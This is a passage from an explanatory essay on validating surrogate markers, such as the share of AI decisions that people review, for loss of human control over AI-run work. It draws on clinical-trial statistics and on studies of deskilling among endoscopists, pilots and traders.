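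A real oversight rule would probably also fail the decisive criterion, either because review takes time from skilled staff or because of selection. Firms that review most decisions voluntarily may have unusually capable staff, and the rule would give many ordinary firms a high marker too. The pass rate among high-marker firms would then fall even if the rule did no harm.

Principal stratification is meant to separate these explanations. Suppose the rule never moves a firm from a high marker to a low one. Each half of the experiment then contains, on average, 40 firms that would have a high marker with or without the rule, 140 that would have one only under the rule, and 20 that would have a low marker either way. The pass rates in the first table are compatible with both accounts below, and with many others.

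| Type of firm | Pass rate without the rule | With the rule, if it does no harm | With the rule, if it harms careful firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker either way (40) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| High marker only under the rule (140) | 43% | 54% | 63% |
| Low marker either way (20) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Causal necessity holds if the rule does no harm, because the pass rate changes only in firms whose marker changes. It fails if the rule harms careful firms, because their pass rate falls by 30 points while their marker stays high. A regulator would want to know whether this harm occurs, since it would be a reason to exempt firms that already review most decisions. But there are 108 passes among the 180 high-marker firms under the rule in either case, so even an experiment with a million firms could not distinguish the two. It is also impossible to verify that the rule never lowers a firm's marker,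 and the data are consistent with it doing so in up to 10% of firms.

Measuring each firm's marker before the experiment would help, because researchers could identify the firms that already reviewed most decisions and compare how often they pass with and without the rule. However, this identifies the groups only if firms would have kept the same habits for the year without the rule, which is doubtful when the AI tools change every few months.

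Noisy measurements and contact between firms would also cause problems. Freedman and colleagues warn that a single cholesterol reading is a noisy measure of a person's usual level, so adjusting for it removes too little of the effect and can make a valid surrogate seem to fail. A review share from one unusual month would cause the same problem. But noise alone would not explain the invented result, because it would tend to leave the adjusted effect between 0 and 8 points instead of reversing it. Contact between firms could matter more. If firms under the rule hired experienced reviewers away from the others, the comparison would exaggerate the rule's benefit.

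If researchers run reversal drills only in firms without the oversight rule, because the drills are disruptive, they have to assume that review predicts success in the same way in firms with the rule. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* classifies this kind of assumption as untestable when there are no outcomes for treated subjects, and proposes observing a small number of those outcomes to correct the bias. For an oversight rule, that would mean running drills in a random sample of the firms that have to follow it.

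## Testing a surrogate across many trials

A single study provides only one pair of effects, one on the marker and one on the outcome, so it cannot show whether treatments that do more for the marker also do more for the outcome. In the late 1990s, statisticians began comparing results across trials to find out. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the method as a graph on which each trial is a point, with the effect on the marker on one axis and the effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict the effect on the outcome in a new trial that measured only the marker.

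This approach is also less strict than the Prentice criteria. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding a good surrogate. Suppose every drug in a class has the same small side effect, which harms patients without changing the marker. The marker would fail the decisive Prentice criterion in every trial. But the side effect would lower every point on the graph by the same amount, so the line would predict the outcome as well as before.

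### The two-stage model

Buyse and colleagues published the standard method in 2000, and Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, review it along with later refinements. In the first stage, researchers estimate the treatment's two effects separately for each trial. Let *i* number the trials and *j* the patients within a trial, and let *Z* be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Then

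*S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = μ<sub>S,*i*</sub> + τ<sub>S,*i*</sub> *Z*<sub>*ij*</sub> + ε<sub>S,*ij*</sub>

*Y*<sub>*ij*</sub> = μ<sub>Y,*i*</sub> + τ<sub>Y,*i*</sub> *Z*<sub>*ij*</sub> + ε<sub>Y,*ij*</sub>

In trial *i*, the μ terms are the control group's averages and the τ terms are the treatment effects. The ε terms measure how far each patient's marker and outcome lie from their group's average.

In the second stage, researchers regress the effects on the outcome on the effects on the marker:

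τ<sub>Y,*i*</sub> = λ<sub>0</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> τ<sub>S,*i*</sub> + *u*<sub>*i*</sub>

The slope λ<sub>1</sub> is the change in the effect on the outcome associated with a one-unit increase in the effect on the marker, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the part of trial *i*'s effect on the outcome that the effect on the marker does not predict.

The individual-level R², from the first stage, is the squared correlation between the two ε terms. It measures how well the marker predicts the outcome among patients in the same trial who received the same treatment. The trial-level R², from the second stage, is the proportion of the variation in τ<sub>Y</sub> between trials that τ<sub>S</sub> explains. Both range from 0 to 1.

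After radiotherapy for prostate cancer, doctors use a blood test to look for signs that the cancer has returned. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy for Adenocarcinoma* compared the time men lived without such a recurrence with their overall survival. Across three groups of trials, the rank correlation between the two among patients was 0.59 to 0.69, and the trial-level R² was 0.56. Counting only recurrences, and not deaths from other causes, lowered the trial-level R² to 0.16. The 0.56 is probably higher partly because a death counts as an event in both the marker and the outcome. A delegation signal that included part of the outcome would look valid for the same reason.

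The surrogate threshold effect is usually more useful to a regulator than R², because it shows how large an effect on the marker must be before it is worth acting on. It is the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. Researchers find it by drawing a 95% prediction interval around the regression line and locating the point where the interval stops including zero. For blood pressure and stroke, Lassere and colleagues put the threshold at 7.1 mmHg.

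The prediction interval widens with error in the new trial's estimate of the effect on the marker, error in the regression line due to the limited number of past trials, and the scatter of trials around the line. Larger and more numerous trials reduce both errors but cannot reduce the scatter, whose variance is (1 − R²) times the variance of the effects on the outcome.

### A worked example

In this invented example, researchers run six randomised experiments, each testing a different human-review rule in several hundred firms. The marker is the share of AI decisions that people review. The outcome is the share of a normal day's work that staff complete without the AI system in a reversal drill.

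| Experiment | Effect on share reviewed (points) | Effect on drill score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +1 |
| B | +20 | +6 |
| C | +30 | +4 |
| D | +40 | +9 |
| E | +50 | +13 |
| F | +60 | +9 |

Among firms in the same experiment and under the same rule, the share reviewed has a variance of 400, the drill score has a variance of 100, and their covariance is 120. The individual-level R² is therefore 120² / (400 × 100) = 0.36, so the share reviewed predicts a firm's drill score only moderately well.

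**Trial-level R².** The best line through the six points is

predicted effect on drill score = 0.4 + 0.19 × effect on share reviewed

The six effects on the drill score average 7 points, and their squared distances from that average add up to 90. The line accounts for 62 of the 90, so the trial-level R² is 0.69.

**Surrogate threshold effect.** If a new rule raises the share reviewed by 20 points, the line predicts a gain of 4.2 points in the drill score, with a 95% prediction interval from −4.2 to 12.5. For a 60-point rise, it predicts a gain of 11.7 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 20.7. The lower limit crosses zero at a rise of about 40 points, which is the threshold. A regulator who saw a rule raise the share by 20 points could not exclude harm, even though all six earlier rules helped.

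These calculations treat the estimated effects as exact. With unlimited experiments and the same scatter, the threshold would fall to about 25 points. Molenberghs and colleagues similarly distinguish a surrogate's potential validity, which assumes perfect knowledge of the regression line, from its practical validity. They add that the threshold should lie well within the range of effects that past treatments have achieved. A threshold of 40 points barely meets that standard, since only two of the six rules had effects clearly above it.

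Six experiments are also too few to estimate R² precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.69 runs from almost 0 to 0.96.

Molenberghs and colleagues encountered the same problem with five trials of the schizophrenia drug risperidone. The marker was a 30-item symptom scale, and the outcome was the doctor's overall impression of the patient's improvement. When they treated each trial as one point, the trial-level R² was between 0.74 and 0.99, depending on the method. When they grouped the patients by investigator instead, making 176 small trials, it was between 0.54 and 0.67. They distrusted the higher figures because a regression on five points can easily overstate the fit. But some investigators had treated only two patients, so the lower figures were not fully reliable either. A few models gave an R² of 0.99 or higher only because the data were too sparse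 for the calculation to work properly.

### Three levels of evidence

Before a health system pays for a new treatment, an assessment body usually judges whether the benefit justifies the cost. These bodies rank the evidence for a surrogate on three levels. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the levels with kidney disease, where the surrogate is the rate at which the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood and the main outcome is kidney failure. The last column of the table is a proposal for applying the levels to delegation.

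| Level | What researchers must show | Kidney disease | Delegation and loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (lowest) | A plausible mechanism | Kidneys cannot fail without losing filtering ability | Arguments about incentives, such as those of Kulveit and colleagues |
| 2 | The marker and the outcome go together | Patients whose filtering declines faster are more likely to reach kidney failure | None for the whole economy |
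| 1 (highest) | Treatments' effects on the marker predict their effects on the outcome | 66 randomised trials | None |

The kidney marker is one of medicine's best surrogates, with a trial-level R² of 0.97 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.00) across the 66 trials. If a treatment slows the annual loss of filtering by 0.75 units compared with the control, the regression predicts a 23% lower rate of kidney failure and closely related events. The regression's intercept is also close to zero, so a treatment that has no effect on the marker probably has little effect on the outcome.

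An international research group took about two decades to reach this point, with access to individual patients' records from the trials. The marker was also unusually closely tied to the outcome, because kidney failure is itself a severe loss of filtering. Delegation is tied much more loosely to loss of control.

Taylor and colleagues warn that evidence from a different disease, class of treatment or comparison may not count as level 1. LDL cholesterol, for example, seems to be a better surrogate with statins than with fibrates, another class of drug that changes blood fats.

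### How often surrogates reach the top level

Many surrogates in use fall well short of the kidney marker. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) examined cancer drug appraisals that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published between February 2022 and May 2023. NICE advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to fund. Of the 47 appraisals with documents available, 18 used surrogates, usually because too few patients had died for the trial to show an effect on survival. Those 18 appraisals discussed 37 surrogates in total.

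| Best evidence offered for the surrogate | Number of surrogates |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 (30%) |
| Observational studies | 7 (19%) |
| Clinical opinion | 12 (32%) |
| None | 7 (19%) |

Even 11 is a lenient count, because some of the cited trial reports gave no measure of association between marker and outcome. The appraisals used an effect on the marker to predict survival for only two of the 37 surrogates. For one of the two, the surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.77, so a drug had to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 23% before one could predict longer survival. The drug under appraisal had cut it by 43%.

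NICE recommended 17 of the 18 treatments, two of them through a special fund for cancer drugs, so missing validation rarely prevented a recommendation. Weak surrogates may not have decided the outcome, since the committees also considered other evidence and the price.

The association can still be weak when the evidence comes from randomised trials. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*, a review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, collected 65 trial-level correlations from 36 articles and classed 34 as low, 16 as medium and 15 as high. Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015) notes that nobody had externally validated the cut-offs for these classes.

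The 65 correlations also leave out surrogates that nobody had tested. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* suggests how many there might be. Among drugs approved between 2005 and 2020, it identifies 73 approved uses without a documented survival benefit. For 35 of these, the researchers found no published study of how the surrogate relates to survival. For the other 38, the published correlation was high for 10, medium for 7 and low for 21.

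*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) grades the evidence for surrogate endpoints in colorectal cancer. Its scoring system gives up to 8 points for the trial-level association but only 2 for the individual-level one. It also considers the quality of the data, the number of trials and how similar the patients and definitions were. The reviewers found 18 articles with 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival.

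| Surrogate | Setting | Median trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without the cancer returning | Stage II and III colon cancer | 0.92 |
| Survival without the cancer growing | Cancer that has spread | 0.55 |
| Share of patients whose tumours shrink | Cancer that has spread | 0.33 |

Only the first of these consistently had high-quality evidence. The ranking fits Fleming's observation that surrogates work best where researchers need them least, since tumour shrinkage can be measured much sooner but predicts much less.

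### Numerical cut-offs

No international agreement exists on how strong a trial-level association has to be. The best-known cut-offs come from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments for the country's health insurers. Ciani, Cantrell and Davis (2014), in *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Advanced Solid Tumors*, explain that IQWiG applies them to the confidence interval for the trial-level correlation R, not to the estimate alone:

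- **High:** the lower confidence limit is at least 0.85.
- **Low:** the upper confidence limit is at most 0.7.
- **Medium:** everything else.

A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to an R² of 0.72, so even a "high" association can leave over a quarter of the variation unexplained. The "medium" label covers both moderate surrogates and ones that researchers have barely tested. It would apply to the six invented experiments, which have a correlation of 0.83 with an interval from 0.06 to 0.98, and also to a hundred experiments with a correlation of 0.78 and a very narrow interval.

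Some researchers apply the rule less strictly than IQWiG does. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, for instance, compared the correlation coefficients themselves with 0.7 and 0.85, a test that is much easier to pass with few trials.

Ciani and colleagues applied IQWiG's scheme and two others to 31 meta-analyses, covering 1,363 trials and more than 290,000 patients, and the schemes often gave different verdicts. Four analyses of colorectal cancer received the second-best of IQWiG's four ratings but scored poorly on another scheme, which required evidence from several classes of drug and different kinds of patient. Ten of the 31 examined only whether the marker and survival were correlated and did not examine treatment effects.

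*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls IQWiG's cut-offs arbitrary, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that any one cut-off could suit every outcome. Molenberghs and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to show that prediction error depends on how unpredictable the outcome is as well as on how strong the surrogate is. A highly unpredictable outcome requires a higher R² for useful predictions, so they recommend studying the outcome's unpredictability before looking for a surrogate. There are no past cases of loss of human control from which to estimate this unpredictability.

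The surrogate threshold effect avoids some of these problems, since it is expressed in the marker's own units and gets larger when there is less evidence. But researchers seldom calculate it. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed 91 studies, and only 19 reported it.

### From drug trials to changes in AI products

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, treats each change to an AI product as a trial. The marker is the score on an automated eval, and the outcome is the effect on real users. His main example is an AI support agent. The eval measures whether the agent's replies resolve customers' problems, and the outcome is whether the customers then manage without a human agent and do not come back within seven days.

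He proves with two constructed cases that a marker can be valid within single studies without being valid across studies, and vice versa.

In one case, every product change satisfies the Prentice criteria. Each change raises the marker by δ, which is either 1 or 2 points, and the outcome is *b* times the marker plus random noise. The marker carries the whole effect, so anyone who knows a user's marker learns nothing more from knowing which version the user had. But *b* varies from one change to the next. It equals *c*/δ, where *c* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the value of δ. The effect on the outcome is then

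*b* × δ = (*c*/δ) × δ = *c*

A change that raises the marker by 2 points is therefore exactly as likely to harm users as one that raises it by 1.

In the other case, each change adds the same amount δ to both the marker and the outcome, each of which has its own random noise. The effect on the marker therefore predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. But within any one change, a user's marker is only a noisy sign of what the change did, so knowing which version the user had still improves the prediction of the outcome, and the Prentice criteria fail.

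In AI delegation, even a flawless experiment on one oversight rule would not justify using the same marker to judge another rule. More review might help staff stay in practice under one rule but exhaust them under another, even if the marker captured the whole effect both times. A marker that failed the single-study test would still be worth testing across many rules.

### Noise in both effects

Researchers never see the true effects, only estimates from limited samples. Random error in these estimates makes a real relationship look weaker. Schultzberg shows that the R² in the raw data tends towards

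observed R² = κ<sub>S</sub> × κ<sub>Y</sub> × true R²

where each κ is a reliability, meaning the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the estimates. In his example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the error adds 1, so κ<sub>S</sub> = 4/5 = 0.8. The true effects on users have a variance of 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so κ<sub>Y</sub> = 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the raw data will show about

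0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company could easily discard a useful eval because of that figure. It can avoid this by subtracting the known error variances before calculating R². This works because independent errors inflate the two variances but don't change the covariance.

The correction can be badly wrong when the errors are not independent. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors raised the average estimate from about 0.6 to 0.86. A delegation study could have this problem if it took the marker and the outcome from the same week's records, since an unusual week would distort both. The corrected R² can also come out as 1 when the true value is 0.6 if a company ran experiments only on changes that had already scored well.

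Combining different kinds of change can even create a relationship from nothing. Suppose the effects on the marker and the outcome are unrelated within each of two equally large groups of changes, and all have a variance of 1. In one group, the average effect is −3 on both measures; in the other, it is +3 on both. Pooling the groups adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so

pooled R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

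That would pass IQWiG's cut-off if the estimate were precise enough, but the marker is useless for choosing between two changes of the same kind.

AI graders add an error that larger samples do not remove. Suppose a new version of the support agent raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The grader recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the style changed, and wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from both. It then passes 58.55% of the old replies and 58.30% of the new ones, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Anthropic's estimate of how much research AI leads also depends on an AI grader, and could have the same error if the grader judged newer models' work differently.

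### What a given R² is worth in practice

Schultzberg turns the surrogate threshold effect into a rule for releasing changes. A company releases a change without an experiment if its eval score rises enough to keep the risk of no benefit or actual harm to users at or below 10%. It rejects a change if the score falls enough to make a benefit equally unlikely. It tests everything in between on real users. With the numbers from the support agent example, the rule gives these results:

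| True trial-level R² | Rise in eval score needed for release (points) | Changes settled without an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 43% |

Even an excellent surrogate would leave more than half of the changes needing an experiment. The percentages depend on the example's other assumptions, including how precise the eval is and how many changes help users. They also assume that the company knows the relationship exactly, but in practice the company must estimate it from past experiments. In simulations with a target risk of 5%, the estimated rule exceeded that risk in 20% of cases with 100 past changes and in 6% with 400. The company would also need to keep auditing some of the changes it released on the score alone.

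In the Upworthy experiments, readers saw different headlines for the same article, and the site recorded which ones they clicked. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Reliability was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, high enough that noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. After correction, the R² across 183 headline changes was only 0.023. The rule would have allowed a headline's release without an experiment only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

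This demonstrates well that a marker can be measured precisely and still be invalid, but we can learn little from it about evals in general. Schultzberg deliberately chose a mismatched marker and outcome, since a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. He also pooled ten types of headline change, with only 9 to 27 examples of each, too few to establish whether the ratings worked for any particular type.

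A few other researchers have begun to use surrogate theory for AI evaluation. Schultzberg cites work by Persson and colleagues on AI models that stand in for human participants in product experiments, and a study by Gupta and colleagues that compares changes in AI-graded scores with business results for customer support agents. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a condition from the medical theory to safety tests in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Under this condition, a test result supports a claim about real harm only if it predicts that harm in the population where people will use the model. Her calculations, however, mainly concern how many test prompts it takes to detect rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts, finding none in 520 prompts is barely evidence of safety.

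## Finding comparable trials for delegation

Researchers validated the kidney marker by comparing 66 randomised trials. Researchers studying delegation have no such collection, because there is only one world economy and people have not yet lost control of it. They can instead look for smaller cases in which delegation changed and someone measured whether people could still do the work, or catch errors in it, without the automated system.

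Four kinds of evidence could supply such cases. The table ranks them by how well each separates the effect of delegation from the effects of other changes at the same time. The ranking and the pairings are proposals.

| Source of evidence | Treatment | Marker | Intermediate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised oversight rules | An approval rule that researchers assign by lot to teams or firms | Share of decisions that take effect without a person's approval | Score in a reversal drill, or catch rate in a seeded-flaw test |
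| Staggered adoption in one sector | An AI system that reaches some branches before others | Share of the work that the system handles | The same tests, in every branch at every stage |
| Differences in law | A law that one country passes and a similar country does not | Share of decisions without approval across an industry | Time firms need to restore a service by hand after an outage |
| Past automation | An older system, such as an autopilot | Share of the work that the older system handles | People's performance with the system off |

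### Randomised oversight rules

Random assignment makes the firms with and without a rule alike at the start, apart from chance differences. A large company could run such trials most easily, since it could assign a new approval rule to a random half of its teams each year. Each rule would add one pair of effects to the two-stage model. But all the results would come from one company's staff and tools, so they might not apply elsewhere.

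Recruiting separate firms would give more varied evidence, though the firms that volunteer may be unusually confident in their staff. Firms also affect one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between different organisations' AI agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. A firm could follow the rule carefully and still do badly because of a supplier's agents. Researchers could limit this problem by assigning the rule to whole regions or supply chains, but 400 firms in 20 regions would leave them with only 20 units to randomise.

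A one-year trial may also be too short, because experienced staff might keep a skill for years after they stop using it. The firm would then lose the skill only when they retired.

### Staggered adoption within a sector

Companies often install a new system in a few branches at a time. Researchers can then compare the branches that have it with those still waiting:

effect = (change where the system arrived) − (change where it had not yet arrived)

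In an invented example, an insurer gives an AI claims system to half its offices in January and to the rest a year later. Over that year, the average drill score falls from 80% to 68% in the first group and from 80% to 77% in the second. The estimated effect is −12 − (−3) = −9 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that lowered scores equally in both groups, such as a run of unusually complicated claims.

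This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. That assumption might be wrong if managers sent the system first to the offices that were losing experienced people. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, and the insurer could avoid the problem by randomizing the order of installation. The waiting offices might also stop training new staff because they know the system is coming, which would make its effect look too small. Once every office has the system, no comparison group remains for measuring slower losses.

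The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) provided a real case in reverse, in which people left a largely automated process. Human traders still worked on its floor until March 2020, when it suspended floor trading because of COVID-19. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025) found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for the affected shares, relative to a control group, and that pricing errors grew. According to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023), the control shares traded on the fully electronic NASDAQ exchange, and pricing errors rose by 2 to 6%.

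The floor traders evidently still contributed something that the algorithms did not. However, markets were in turmoil, and the comparison removes only the part of the turmoil that affected both groups of shares equally. The study also measured how well the market worked, not whether people could have taken it over.

### Differences in law

Suppose one country requires a person to approve every mortgage refusal and its neighbour does not. Researchers could compare how quickly banks in each country resume lending by hand after their AI systems fail. The best comparison might be between branches of the same bank on either side of the border.

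Countries do not pass laws at random, though. A country may adopt the rule because its banks have had a serious failure, and that failure could itself have led them to train more staff. Governments also tend to change several things at once, so a new approval rule might come with audits and larger fines. Banks could move the work to another country. Above all, few countries will pass comparable laws in any given decade, and each law may count as only one case even if it covers thousands of firms.

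Past automation is usually an even weaker comparison, and the older systems were much narrower than current AI agents. But researchers have already tested people who worked with those systems. Colonoscopy, aviation and share trading are useful cases because each has evidence on both the automation and people's ability to work without it.

### Endoscopists and AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. Some endoscopists now use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the endoscopists still did some examinations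 without it.

In the three months before the software arrived, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In about the three months after it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

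On days with the software, the detection rate was 25.3%. This was about 3 points above the rate on unaided days but about 3 points below the original unaided rate, although the latter difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Comparing only the aided and unaided days would show just the improvement. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit because using it had made the doctors in the comparison worse at working without it. An oversight trial could overstate the rule's benefit in the same way if reviewers followed the rule on some days and not on others. Assigning whole teams or firms either to follow the rule or not would avoid this.

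The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The result held after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). It is also unclear how much the fall harmed patients, since the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

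A later Norwegian study did not find a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

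| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate at the start, but some loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio, unadjusted for differences between patients, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were, on average, nearly two years into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but the study included only six doctors.

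Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could explain the conflict. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days but still used AI on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any decline in their performance may have worn off. For delegation, the Polish situation is closer to a sudden outage and the Norwegian one to a planned withdrawal. A reversal drill that lasts several weeks could measure both.

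Researchers could not combine the two studies to validate a delegation signal. Each study provides only one change in AI use, and they measured detection differently. Detection is itself a surrogate for preventing cancer. All the doctors worked in centres that could switch the software off, but an economy reorganised around AI might not be able to do the same.

### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The airline chose nearly all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their work, because skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer. During a 45-minute simulated flight, the researchers disabled the autopilot, so the pilots had to land by hand.

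Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) went outside the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences. The captains had over four times as many flying hours but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the study could not isolate the effect of practice.

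*Flying the Needles* (2016) largely dealt with the problem of rank by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. This is good evidence that pilots need regular practice to keep their manual skills, but weaker evidence about automation, because long-haul pilots also make fewer landings of any kind.

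The loss of skill may depend on the task. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though most rarely practised without automated guidance. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one pilot made no significant errors.

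The researchers also ran a kind of seeded-flaw test, in which they made instruments fail and secretly turned off the system that would have warned the pilots. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed the altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude. A seeded-flaw test for AI reviewers should likewise record what people do after they notice a problem. Reversal drills should also include unfamiliar situations, because staff who can carry out the routine steps may no longer be able to diagnose a fault.

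Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation, so they could not show how much of the weakness was due to automation. Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) has the same limitation. He asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres by hand and found that their performance was below the standard for an airline licence.

Oversight can discourage practice. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in flight data monitoring systems. A company that flagged every departure from its AI system's recommendations might similarly discourage its staff from using their own judgment.

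### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the regulators' report. A fund manager had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' algorithms began to pass the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund manager's algorithm sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the fund manager had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using several algorithms and some manual orders.

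An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price began to recover. Many firms' systems for trading individual shares then paused automatically, and staff had to decide what to do. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their traders could keep up with only some of the securities. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled all of these trades after the market closed.

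People therefore could not run the whole market by hand, but they could still undo many of the worst results. A study of delegation should measure these two abilities separately. The crash also suggests that human backup can fail when many firms need it at once, even if each firm could manage on an ordinary day.

Nobody could estimate the strength of a signal from this case, because it is a single event that became famous for going wrong, and the evidence about manual trading comes from interviews, not a test. The behaviour of the fastest automated traders might not have given a warning. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every account that traded the contract that day and on the three days before. The high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. These traders and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000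 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

### How many cases would be enough

Suppose researchers eventually collect the same signal and the same intermediate outcome in 8 sectors and find a correlation of *r* = 0.8. To calculate a confidence interval, they first convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)] = ½ ln(1.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.10

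The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of independent units. The 95% confidence limits are *z* ± 1.96 standard errors, converted back to correlations.

| Units | Standard error of *z* | 95% interval for *z* | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.22 to 1.98 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.78 to 1.42 | 0.65 to 0.89 |

With 8 sectors, the signal might explain from 5 to 93% of the variation in the outcome. With 40, the range is 42 to 79%, which is narrow enough to be useful. But the correlation's lower limit is still well below the 0.85 that IQWiG requires for a "high" rating. A study that found a correlation of 0.9 would need about 86 units for its lower limit to reach 0.85.

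Small samples can give imprecise estimates. In Casner and colleagues' experiment with 16 pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The same formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.83.

The unit depends on the purpose of the signal. A correlation between levels of delegation and drill scores across 40 sectors might help a forecaster. To judge policies, researchers would need 40 interventions, each with a measured effect on both the signal and the outcome. Errors in those measurements would tend to weaken the observed correlation, so researchers might need considerably more than 40.

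### Sectors that share a model

The formula assumes that the units are independent, but banks, hospitals and law firms may all use the same company's AI model. If an update makes the model more reliable, all three may delegate more and practise less. Those changes would have a single cause, so they would not be three separate confirmations.

Statisticians have a standard correction for data that fall into groups like this. If each supplier serves *m* units, the variance of an estimated regression slope is larger than the usual formula suggests by a factor of approximately

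1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ<sub>S</sub> × ρ<sub>u</sub>

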